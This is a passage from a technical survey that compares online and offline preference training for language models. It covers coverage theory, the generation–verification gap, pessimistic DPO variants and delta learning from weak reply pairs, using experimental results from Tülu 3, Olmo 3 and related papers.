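where $\pi_{\text{online}}$ maximises the KL-penalised score of a frozen reward model. Global coverage is therefore enough for DPO, and online training can manage with less.

The second guarantee depends on the reward model's scores staying between $-R'$ and $R'$. The best policy for a learned reward $\hat r$ is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(\hat r/\beta)/Z$, so its KL divergence from the reference model is

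$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\hat r\big]/\beta - \log Z \;\le\; \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r]\big)/\beta \;\le\; 2R'/\beta$$

With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the divergence is at most 20, and no reply can become more than about 485 million times as likely as before. That limit is loose, but global coverage involves far larger ratios. If each of a reply's 50 tokens has a probability of 37%, the whole reply has a probability of about $2.6 \times 10^{-22}$, and a policy that always wrote it would have made it about $3.9 \times 10^{21}$ times as likely. Neither guarantee is much use for judging the quality of a real model, but the comparison shows why it helps to limit how far the policy can move.

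The online advantage disappears without the limit on scores. If the reward model gave the third reply in the example an unlimited score, PPO would fail too. Song and colleagues consider a limit realistic because developers commonly clip or normalise scores during online training. DPO's implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, has no built-in limit.

### DPO with unlabelled samples

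If the missing ingredient is a KL penalty on the policy's own replies, it should be possible to add it to DPO. Song and colleagues do this in HyPO, short for hybrid preference optimization. Each step computes the DPO loss on a batch of fixed pairs, samples new replies from the current policy, and uses them to estimate the KL divergence. Training then minimises

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

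with the constant $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty. The researchers compared the two methods on Reddit summaries, using Pythia models, a family of open language models. GPT-4 judged summaries of 600 posts, and the figures are averages over three training runs.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
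| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO won more often while staying closer to the reference model. The improvement is clearer for the larger model, because the smaller model's results varied by about 2.4 points between runs.

On general chat, HyPO raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 to 32.2%, compared with 30.9% for DPO. HyPO left the model's MT-Bench score about the same as before training, at 8.09, while DPO lowered it. The chat version of HyPO also penalised long replies, so the KL penalty may not explain the whole difference. Sampling increased training time from 3 hours to 18.

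Unlabelled samples therefore recover part of the online advantage, but HyPO still has a lower win rate than PPO on summaries. Song and colleagues conclude that their theory may leave out some benefit of online training, and suggest that a separate reward model might generalise better than DPO's implicit one.

Swamy and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that the KL penalty is the whole explanation. Some successful offline methods have no explicit penalty for leaving the reference model. Online methods also win on some tasks where staying close to that model helps little. In their own experiments, online training did better than offline training even when both used the same form of regularisation.

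### Avoiding uncertain replies without sampling

An offline method can also protect itself against poor coverage by being *pessimistic*, which means marking down replies whose quality the data leave uncertain. The theoretical aim is a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover one good policy $\pi^*$. For a single prompt, the relevant quantity is

$$C^* = \sum_y \frac{\pi^*(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y)}$$

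where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of replies in the data. This number stays moderate if the data often contain the replies that $\pi^*$ writes, whatever else they leave out.

Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO require $\pi_{\text{data}}$ or an approximation of it. Developers often have neither, for example when the replies come from several proprietary models. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* by training several policies on separate parts of the data. Apart from a correction for each policy's baseline, their method, PEPO, gives each reply the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns to it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If three policies give one reply 30%, 28% and 2%, PEPO uses 2%. If they give another reply 20%, 22%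 and 19%, it uses 19%, so the second reply ends up with a much higher probability than the first.

In experiments comparing DPO with PEPO, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped. PEPO's rose and then levelled off when the ensemble was large enough. At each method's best point, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons on a Llama 8B model, against 70.7% and 69.7% for two earlier pessimistic methods. On Mistral 7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Using too many policies made the results worse on two of the models, since each policy then learned from fewer pairs.

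These results show that some over-optimisation can be avoided without fresh samples during training. They don't show that pessimism matches online training, because Barla and colleagues did not compare the two. Their guarantee also applies only to cases where no reply reveals anything about another, so it gives no reason to expect replies better than those in the data. When replies share features, all the policies in an ensemble can favour the same wrong reply. In the earlier example, policies trained on separate sets of comparisons between A and B would all favour the unseen reply C, whether it was excellent or terrible.

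### When the two routes lead to the same policy

Swamy and colleagues look for the explanation in what the models have to learn. They begin with a theorem about when online and offline training must agree. A policy can serve as a reward model if one takes the log probability of a whole reply as its score:

$$r_\pi(y) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ the text before it. Suppose the separate reward model can express exactly the scoring functions that policies can express in this way. Offline training then finds the policy $\hat\pi$ whose scores make the judges' recorded choices most probable. A separate reward model trained on the same pairs finds the same scores, $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$. Without a reference model, the next stage of online training seeks the policy that maximises average score plus entropy, a measure of how varied its replies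 are. The solution is

$$\frac{\exp(\hat r(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(\hat r(y'))} = \frac{\hat\pi(y)}{\sum_{y'}\hat\pi(y')} = \hat\pi(y)$$

so training ends at the policy that the offline method had already found. A second theorem establishes the same for DPO with a reference model, provided that the available policies include the ideal solution. Both theorems assume perfect optimisation, but they hold for any number of pairs and any coverage.

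This seems to contradict Song and colleagues, who attribute the difference between the methods to coverage. But they limit the separate reward model's scores and not DPO's implicit ones, so the two reward models can't express the same functions and the theorem doesn't apply.

### The gap in a controlled test

To find out which assumption fails in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model started from the same SFT model as the policy and learned from the same pairs, with one extra layer to produce a score. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries formed a new pair. DPO then trained the policy on these new pairs with the same settings as the offline version.

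GPT-4o judged the online version clearly better. Its lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points when the researchers repeated the test with smaller and smaller fractions of the human comparisons. Both versions trained for the same number of steps, so extra training does not explain the lead. A round of online training with no new human judgments also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO.

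One possible explanation is that new samples make a good policy easier to compute, even if they are redundant in theory. Extra correct digits can similarly make a sudoku easier when the original ones already determine the solution. To test this, the researchers added prompts from the SFT dataset to the online round, which nearly tripled the amount of data but hardly changed the win rate. This counts against the idea that more samples of any kind help. However, the new samples came from the same policy, so the test doesn't show whether samples from a later policy would have helped.

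Another possibility is that reward models benefit more than policies from varied data. The human comparisons used summaries from many sources, so the researchers replaced them with pairs written by the SFT model and judged by GPT-4o. An online round starting from the SFT model now only matched offline DPO, but one starting from the offline DPO policy still brought an improvement.

### Checking a summary and writing one

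Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on a *generation–verification gap*, which exists when checking an answer is simpler than producing one. In their example of a maze, checking a route requires knowing only whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding a route from any starting point requires knowing which way to turn in every cell.

A policy faces a similar task at each token. The best policy must rate a possible next token $a$ by the quality of everything that could follow it:

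$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } s,\,a} \exp(r(y))$$

where $s$ is the prompt and the text so far. A reward model needs to learn only $r$, the score of a finished reply. DPO fits $Q$ directly to the pairs, although $Q$ can be complicated even when $r$ is simple. Online training first fits a simple $r$, then uses sampling to find a policy that does well by it. This narrows the search to policies that are best for some simple reward. If offline training could somehow restrict itself to the same policies, it would find the same one under ideal conditions.

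The reward model in these experiments had as many parameters as the policy, but Swamy and colleagues argue that large neural networks still tend to learn simple functions when simple functions fit the data. In support, they found that a much smaller reward model selected summaries in best-of-n about as well as one of the policy's size, and that a much larger one did no better. Reward models with the extra layer also predicted held-out human choices better than scores based on a policy's token probabilities. The more accurate a model was on held-out pairs, the better it performed in best-of-n as $n$ increased.

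If this hypothesis is right, the online advantage should disappear when checking is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction in two ways:

- **Two-word summaries.** With so few words, there is little to plan, and the best policy follows almost directly from the scores. GPT-4o supplied the training pairs and the judgments. Online training improved the win rate over offline DPO by only about 1 point.
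- **Word overlap.** The researchers replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words of a human-written summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. To score a summary, one must know the human-written text, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it. Online training brought no improvement. Another pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

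These tests are valuable because they could have contradicted the hypothesis, but each result has other possible explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed set of pairs represents the likely replies much better, and the coverage explanation also predicts a small gap. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model given only a new post cannot determine the exact words of the human summary. If its rankings were poor, training on them would fail even if checking and writing were unrelated.

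The steady lead across dataset sizes is also inconclusive. Under the hypothesis, the gap should vanish with unlimited data, because the pairs would eventually determine the best choice at every token. Swamy and colleagues infer that closing the gap in summarisation would take far more pairs than they had.

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* accepts that separate reward models generalise better but disputes the reason.

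According to this 2025 paper, a language model that doubles as a reward model relies more on superficial cues from individual tokens, so its scores become less reliable when the wording changes, even if the meaning doesn't. The paper also presents evidence against the claim that such a model struggles because it must be able to both write replies and check them. If so, the online advantage may come from how the reward model computes its scores rather than from a general difference between checking and writing.

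### When each method has the advantage

The equivalence theorem assumes that the models can represent what they need to learn. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when they cannot. It assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and measures success by true reward minus the KL penalty. "Two-stage training" here means fitting a reward model and then optimising the policy against it.

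| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the ideal policy** | Both methods reach the ideal policy | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | Two-stage training is at least as good | Either can win |

When the policy is too limited but the reward model is not, two-stage training learns the correct reward and then finds the best policy available. DPO finds the policy that best predicts the judges' choices, which may not produce the best replies. When the reward model is too limited but the policy is not, two-stage training optimises the wrong target, while DPO can still learn the ideal policy from the pairs.

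In Shi and colleagues' analysis, fresh samples don't always help, even with fresh labels. When only the policy is too limited, online DPO can still do worse than two-stage training, even if it receives true preferences between its own new replies. When the policy and the reward model are too limited in the same way, ordinary DPO and two-stage training tie, and online DPO can beat both. A limited model cannot be right about every reply, but fresh comparisons can make it more accurate on the replies that matter for the current policy.

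With limited data, the separate reward model can have an advantage even if both models can express the right answer. Shi and colleagues study two-token replies described by $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect the reward of the first token. With $n$ pairs, a reward model that exploits this can reduce its squared error to about $k \log d / n$, while DPO's error is at least proportional to $d/n$. With 1,000 features, 10 of them relevant, the reward model's expression is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants. DPO loses the benefit because its first token must also reflect the value of what may follow, which depends on the reference model and can involve all the features. This result makes Swamy and colleagues' argument about $Q$ precise.

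The lower limit on DPO's error applies only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$. In that range, the proof guarantees an error of at most about $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$ for the reward-learning method that is practical to compute, which is larger than $d/n$. The proof therefore establishes the advantage only for a method that is hard to compute.

Experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) matched the main predictions. Two-stage training did better than online DPO when the researchers froze half of the policy's layers and used a perfect reward model, but worse when they used a full policy and a weak reward model. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, reward models ranked replies better than DPO's implicit reward when pairs were scarce.

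Shi and colleagues also reinterpret the test in which the SFT model wrote all the pairs, citing it as evidence that online DPO adds little when the policy is too limited. Swamy and colleagues emphasise that online training still improved the DPO policy in the same test. The generation–verification hypothesis does not easily explain why the SFT model did not benefit too, because fitting a simple reward model first should have helped both. Whether the samples came from the old policy or an improved one apparently also mattered.

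### Coverage that improves during training

Song and colleagues treat coverage as fixed, but in online training the policy that writes the replies keeps changing. The principle behind *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, is that a better policy also collects more useful comparisons. Let $r_k$ be the distance between the policy's parameters and those of the ideal policy after $k$ rounds, and let $C(r)$ measure how poorly a policy at distance $r$ can cover the ideal one. With $n$ new pairs per round and a constant $c$, the error shrinks roughly according to

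$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{c}{n}\, C(r_k)$$

The paper shows that $C(r)$ is at most $e^{2r}$. Suppose it equals this bound, the starting distance is 3, and $c/n = 0.001$. The first round reduces the distance to 0.64, the second to 0.06 and the third to 0.03. If all three batches came from the starting model instead, the distance would still be 0.37, and reaching 0.03 would take about 360 batches.

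More generally, to reach a small error $\varepsilon$ from a starting distance $R$, an offline method needs on the order of $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ pairs in the worst case. Online DPO needs about the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C(R)\log(R/\varepsilon)$. Poor initial coverage therefore raises the number of pairs needed for every gain in accuracy offline, while online it mainly affects the early rounds. It still sets a minimum number of pairs for both. If the starting model almost never writes informative replies, the first batch must be very large, even with ordinary online sampling.

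The theorem makes strong assumptions. It assumes that a single hidden score determines the judges' choices, that the policy is a simple function of fixed features, and that some setting of its parameters gives the ideal policy. It also assumes that the ideal policy's replies vary enough in every feature and that each round minimises the loss exactly. Most importantly, it requires the original source of preferences to judge every new batch, so the main result assumes fresh labels and doesn't by itself explain why fresh samples help without them.

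A second theorem covers *reward distillation*, which trains the policy to reproduce the differences between a frozen reward model's scores. Repeated sampling again brings rapid progress, but the theorem's upper bound on the error never falls below the reward model's own error. Fresh samples can thus help a policy match the reward model, but they cannot correct its errors. Even this benefit is not universal, because in the simple setting of the first theorem, enough scored replies from the starting model would determine the policy exactly, making further rounds unnecessary.

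The accompanying experiments did use frozen reward models. In one, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters generated pairs of summaries, and a larger reward model picked the better summary in each pair. The Pythia model kept improving when DPO used new samples in each of five rounds, but when DPO made five passes over the first round's pairs, it soon stopped improving and then got worse. The same reward model labelled both sets, so better labels cannot explain the difference.

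On general chat, three passes of off-policy DPO raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 32.0% to 41.3%. Online DPO reached 39.8% after one round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three. It overtook off-policy DPO only in the second round, when the model began training on samples from an improved version of itself, as the coverage principle predicts.

### Where the explanations conflict

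The explanations overlap in what they predict, but they differ on what would close the gap between online and offline training.

| Explanation | What fresh samples do | When the gap should close |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (Song and colleagues) | Reveal when the policy drifts away from the reference model | The pairs represent every reply the policy might drift towards |
| Generation–verification gap (Swamy and colleagues) | Help find the best policy for a simple reward | Checking is as hard as writing, or data are unlimited |
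| Improving coverage (*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*) | Provide comparisons closer to the ideal policy's replies | The starting model already covers the ideal policy well |

On any of these views, longer replies should widen the gap, because they are harder both to cover and to plan. The two-word experiment changed both coverage and the difficulty of writing, so a better test would vary the difficulty while keeping coverage the same.

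Tang and colleagues' results with shuffled data count against all three explanations. They trained offline on every pair from a successful online run, in random order, and this usually helped little. If the fixed data merely lacked good replies, adding them should have helped much more. The shuffled data also included the judgments of the simpler model, so training on them should have helped more if the policy had lacked only those judgments. If later batches are more informative, they should remain so in a different order, at least for a learner that fits the whole dataset.

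The theorems cannot explain why the order of the pairs matters, because they describe the policy that minimises a loss, and shuffling the pairs doesn't change the minimum. Real training takes a limited number of small steps, and the poor rankings by Tang and colleagues' policies suggest that it stops far from the optimum. The effect of each step depends on what the policy writes at that moment. Tajwar and colleagues' formula for mode-seeking updates, in which replies that are currently rare change slowly, fits the effect of order better than any of the theorems. It would also explain why shuffling did little harm when the policy learned by imitation, since imitation updates can be large even for a rare reply.

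## Pairs of weak replies that improve a stronger model, 2025–2026

Some models have learned a great deal from fixed pairs of mediocre replies, although Tang and colleagues' policies learned little from fixed pairs of excellent ones. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that the difference in quality between two replies, which they call the delta, can improve a model that already writes as well as the better reply. A dataset supports the hypothesis if training on its pairs makes the model write better replies than the chosen ones, while imitating the chosen replies does not help the model or even harms it. A model trained with DPO on fixed pairs would have to surpass the chosen replies without the fresh samples that Brown and colleagues' game-playing agents had in 2019.

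The idea came from a test on UltraFeedback. Geng and colleagues removed all replies from models about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct or stronger, then trained that model and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the rest. Training the 8B model to imitate the chosen replies lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. The 3B model's average fell from 57.8 to 54.0 with imitation and rose to 59.0 with DPO.

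### Two controlled tests

The researchers then chose a quality they could count, the number of bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 per reply before training.

| Training | Chosen replies | Rejected replies | Headings after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 9 headings | none | 24.6 |
| Imitation | 3 headings | none | 4.4 |
| Imitation | 2 headings | none | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
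| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate replies with three headings reduced the number of headings it wrote, but training it to prefer three headings to two raised the number to 81.1. Reversing the preference lowered the number, and pairs with equal numbers of headings changed almost nothing, so the difference between the replies in each pair must have caused the increase.

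This is also runaway extrapolation. The trained model turned nearly every word into a heading, which no reader would want. Someone who likes exactly three headings would prefer three to two, but so would someone who wants as many as possible, and the pairs don't distinguish between these preferences.

The second test measured general quality. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B Instruct answered the same 50,000 prompts. DPO then trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers, so no chosen reply could be better than what it already wrote. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and training it to prefer the 3B model's answers lowered it to 63.2. The gain of 0.4 points is small, but the drop when the preference was reversed suggests that its direction mattered.

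### Replacing strong supervision in Tülu 3

The main experiment used Tülu 3, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1 8B. For 271,000 prompts, Tülu 3's developers collected replies from models with up to 72 billion parameters and had GPT-4o score them, which cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting point, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but replaced all the replies. Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct wrote every chosen reply and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct every rejected one. The larger model's reply always counted as better, so nobody judged the pairs.

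| Benchmark | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Qwen 2.5 3B (chosen replies) | Tülu after DPO on weak pairs | Tülu after DPO on original pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.0 | 77.7 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 31.2 | 63.1 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 12.2 | 17.8 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 71.3 | 64.0 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common errors) | 46.8 | 57.2 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
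| Average of 11 benchmarks | 57.2 | 57.5 | 63.4 | 63.0 |

Training on the weak pairs worked as well on average as training on the original data, although GPT-4o rated the weak pairs' chosen replies lower, at 3.98 out of 5 against 4.44. But the 3B model scores twice as high as the student on MATH, so the student's gain there may be ordinary learning from a better source. About a third of the total gain comes from AlpacaEval, on which a judge model compares chat replies.

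Another dataset gives cleaner evidence. Its chosen replies came from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which scored 66.2 on GSM8K, and its rejected replies came from the 0.5B model. Training on these pairs raised the student's GSM8K score from 76.0 to 79.8 and its average over all 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 59.3. The 1.5B model averaged 45.8. When the chosen replies came from Llama 3.2 3B, which scored 75.7 on GSM8K, and the rejected ones from Llama 3.2 1B, the student reached 81.5 on GSM8K.

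The recipe also improved another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT. Its score rose from 50.0 to 55.0 after training on pairs in which the reply from Qwen's 3B model was preferred to the reply from Qwen's 1.5B model, and to 54.8 after training on the original OLMo 2 preference data.

### Labels from weak models

Ranking replies by the size of the model that wrote them agreed with GPT-4o's choices on 80.5% of the pairs. Training on the Tülu pairs gave an average score of 63.4 with the size-based labels and 62.9 with GPT-4o's, so this experiment did not need a strong model either to write the replies or to judge them.

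Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, kept existing replies and weakened only the judge. They trained a small language model on 30% of the human comparisons in a dataset and let it label the other 70%. A larger model then learned from those labels, with each pair weighted by the small model's confidence:

$$C = 2\,\sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big) - 1$$

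A pair has little influence when the small model's scores for its two replies are close. A lead of 0.2 points gives a weight of 0.10, compared with 0.76 for a lead of 2 points.

With a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, a 7B student did better than one trained by DPO on all the human comparisons. Averaged over four datasets, a reward model scored the first student's replies above those of its SFT version 70.6% of the time, compared with 65.1% for the second student. Yet the small judges agreed with the human choices on only 63% to 69% of pairs. The first student may have done better because individual human choices are noisy, and a model fitted to many of them smooths out some of the noise.

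These scores come from a reward model instead of people. The comparison is also indirect, because each student's score measures improvement over its own SFT version, and those versions were trained on different chosen replies. The experiment supports the use of weak labels, but it doesn't test whether students surpass weak replies.

### How large the difference must be

To find out what makes a pair useful, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated samples of each model's replies from 1 to 5. Tülu's average score after training rose with the gap between the two models' ratings, up to a gap of about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu data followed the same trend.

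Training Tülu to prefer the 72B model's replies over those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse, even though the chosen replies were better. Both the chosen and the rejected replies became less likely during this training. The researchers suspect that Tülu was unlearning good behaviour, because even the rejected replies were much better than its own. Tang and colleagues had seen a similar failure with pairs of replies from two well-trained policies.

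Once the source of the chosen replies was about as good as the student, stronger sources brought little further improvement. Chosen replies from the 1.5B model helped less than the others. Both findings compare the best result for each source of chosen replies, whichever model wrote the rejected ones. Imitation helped only if the source was stronger than the student, and even imitating the 72B model improved Tülu less than DPO with 3B replies did. This comparison is somewhat unfair to imitation, since Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already imitated replies by people and by GPT-4o.

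### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove that the effect can occur in logistic regression, a simple model for choosing between two answers. Each question is a list $x$ of $d$ random numbers, and the correct answer is 1 if $\langle \theta^*, x\rangle \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise, where $\theta^*$ is a hidden vector. A model is another vector, $\theta$. Its alignment with the truth, $\alpha$, is the cosine of the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$, and its accuracy is

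$$1 - \frac{\arccos \alpha}{\pi}$$

A student with alignment $\alpha_0$ learns from two teachers. The stronger teacher, with alignment $\alpha_c$, supplies the chosen answer to every question, and the weaker one, with alignment $\alpha_r$, supplies the rejected answer. When the teachers agree, the pushes towards and away from their answer cancel, so the student learns only from questions on which they differ. On average, training moves it in the direction

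$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

The component of $v$ along the truth is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive however poor both teachers are. The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors. Let $e_0$ be the student's own error, meaning the part of its unit vector at right angles to $\theta^*$, and let $e_v$ be the corresponding part of $v$. A sufficiently small step improves the student if

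$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 \langle e_0, e_v\rangle > 0$$

The first term is the useful signal. The second measures how far the teachers' errors reinforce the student's own.

As an illustration, with numbers that are not from the paper, let the student's alignment be 0.8 and the teachers' 0.5 and 0.3. Their accuracies are then about 79.5%, 66.7% and 59.7%. Suppose all three models' errors are at right angles to one another. Then $\kappa = 0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.072$, and training can help. The error part of $v$ has a squared length of $0.75 + 0.91 = 1.66$, so after a step of size $\lambda$ the student's alignment is

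$$\frac{0.8 + 0.2\lambda}{\sqrt{(0.8 + 0.2\lambda)^2 + 0.36 + 1.66\lambda^2}}$$

A step of 0.05 raises it to 0.802, close to the best possible value. A step of 0.3 lowers it to 0.77 because the accumulated errors outweigh the gain. If the two teachers make mostly the same mistakes, their errors largely cancel in the difference. With a squared length of 0.1 instead of 1.66, the best reachable alignment is about 0.83, and the student's accuracy rises to 81%.

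In the first case, $\kappa$ would turn negative if the component of $v$ along the student's error exceeded 0.15. With many dimensions, chance rarely produces that much overlap, because random directions are nearly at right angles. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% can improve a student with 80% accuracy.

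Language models do not make random errors, because they learn from much the same text. Errors that both teachers share help the student, but an error that the student shares only with the stronger teacher gets worse. The theorem also covers only questions with two possible answers that are always available, so it explains how a student can choose better than its teachers but not how it could write something new.

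### Whether the chosen replies must be good

About a month later, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied the same starting model and reached a nearly opposite conclusion. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, they found that the quality of the chosen replies matters most and that the quality of the rejected replies matters much less. They consider it unreasonable to expect a model trained with DPO to write much better replies than the chosen ones.

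One of their theorems states that a training step does not change the probability of a good reply that the data never cover. This can hold only where replies share no features, so it does not apply to language models. A second theorem is more informative. If the chosen replies are independent draws from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones from $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

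$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Pan and colleagues emphasise the case where $\beta = 1$ and the rejected replies come from the reference model. The formula then reduces to $\pi_w$, so the policy ends up exactly as good as the source of the chosen replies. In other cases, the formula allows the policy to do much better. Suppose replies are either excellent or ordinary, and the reference model writes an excellent one 1% of the time, the chosen source 2% and the rejected source 0.5%. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy writes excellent replies 3.9% of the time, more often than the chosen source. With $\beta = 0.1$, it writes them more than 99.9% of the time. The improvement depends on how much more often the chosen source writes a reply than the rejected source does, even if both write it rarely.

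In the experiments, a reward model sorted five replies to each prompt into quality tiers, and Pan and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on different combinations. These are their results with UltraFeedback prompts:

| Chosen over rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7 | 76.8 | 46.8 |
| Low over worst | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| Medium over worst | 26.7 | 78.6 | 58.0 |
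| High over worst | 30.9 | 79.5 | 61.3 |
| Best over worst | 36.5 | 80.4 | 62.2 |
| Best over high | 33.6 | 79.0 | 58.7 |

Raising the tier of the chosen replies also widens the gap between them and the rejected ones, so the researchers tested the two effects separately. Improving the chosen replies while keeping the gap similar added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval, but widening the gap with the same chosen replies added only 0.8 to 1.4.

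Most of these findings are compatible with those of Geng and colleagues. Even pairs from the two lowest tiers improved all three scores in the table, as delta learning predicts, and both groups found that widening the gap between chosen and rejected replies adds little once the gap is large enough. They disagree on whether chosen replies better than the student's own are worth obtaining. The choice of benchmark probably explains part of this disagreement. Between the lowest and highest chosen tiers, AlpacaEval rose by 10.7 points but GSM8K by only 1.1, and AlpacaEval is just one of the 11 benchmarks in Geng and colleagues' average. Weak pairs can also lower scores. On prompts from another dataset, Open Assistant 2, pairs from the lowest tiers reduced the IFEval score from 74.3 to 66.5.

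Pan and colleagues also tried a method in which the chosen replies stayed fixed and the current policy wrote the rejected ones. They prove that for small $\beta$ this is nearly the same as imitating the chosen replies, and the two performed similarly in their experiment, where the method scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval and imitation scored 35.8. As the policy approaches the source of the chosen replies, the difference between chosen and rejected replies disappears, so training no longer pushes the policy beyond the chosen ones. A fixed set of poor rejected replies preserves that difference.

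### Delta learning in Olmo 3 and other reasoning models

The Allen Institute for AI adopted the method for its next family of open models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report, the developers of the reasoning models used 200,000 prompts, with chosen replies from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. They had a practical reason, since few openly available models wrote out their reasoning, and the usual approach needs many different models for a judge to compare. A test on a development version of the 7B model gave these results:

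| Model | Average of 10 benchmarks | AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (chosen replies) | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (rejected replies) | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| Further SFT on chosen replies | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

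The contrast between chosen and rejected replies clearly taught the student something that imitation did not. But the model that wrote the chosen replies was much stronger than the student and remained so, so this is a weaker test of the hypothesis than the Tülu experiments. Oddly, imitating this stronger model made the student worse. The developers conjecture that the stronger model's replies were weaker than those the student had already learned from during SFT.

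The preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without long reasoning, included about 125,000 pairs from the same two Qwen models and another 125,000 that GPT-4.1 selected from the replies of a varied pool of models. The developers found that these two main kinds complemented each other. A further 10,000 pairs covered longer conversations. DPO raised the 7B Instruct model's score on MATH from 65.1 to 79.6.

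Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested delta learning by training Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model from Nvidia, on mathematics problems with replies from two small, weaker models, s1-7B and s1-3B. Training it to prefer the 7B replies to the 3B ones improved it about as much as training it on pairs from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1 whose answers a program had checked. Training it to imitate the s1-7B replies made it worse.

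When the rejected replies still came from s1-3B but the chosen replies came from stronger and stronger models, mathematics scores barely changed, while science and programming scores kept improving. Nemotron-8B was already good at mathematics, which may have left little room for gains.

Lee and colleagues then sorted replies from one model, Nemotron-4B, by whether the final answer was correct. Training on pairs that favored correct solutions over incorrect ones worked best, raising the average mathematics score from about 71.1 to 73.0. Pairs of two incorrect solutions still gave 71.9, and even reversed pairs, which favored incorrect solutions over correct ones, brought a gain. The researchers infer that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the answer. For reversed pairs, this would require the wrong solutions to be better reasoned than the right ones in some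 respect. Some of these small gains may instead come from preference training in general, though training on reversed pairs made Geng and colleagues' model worse.

### New abilities or existing ones

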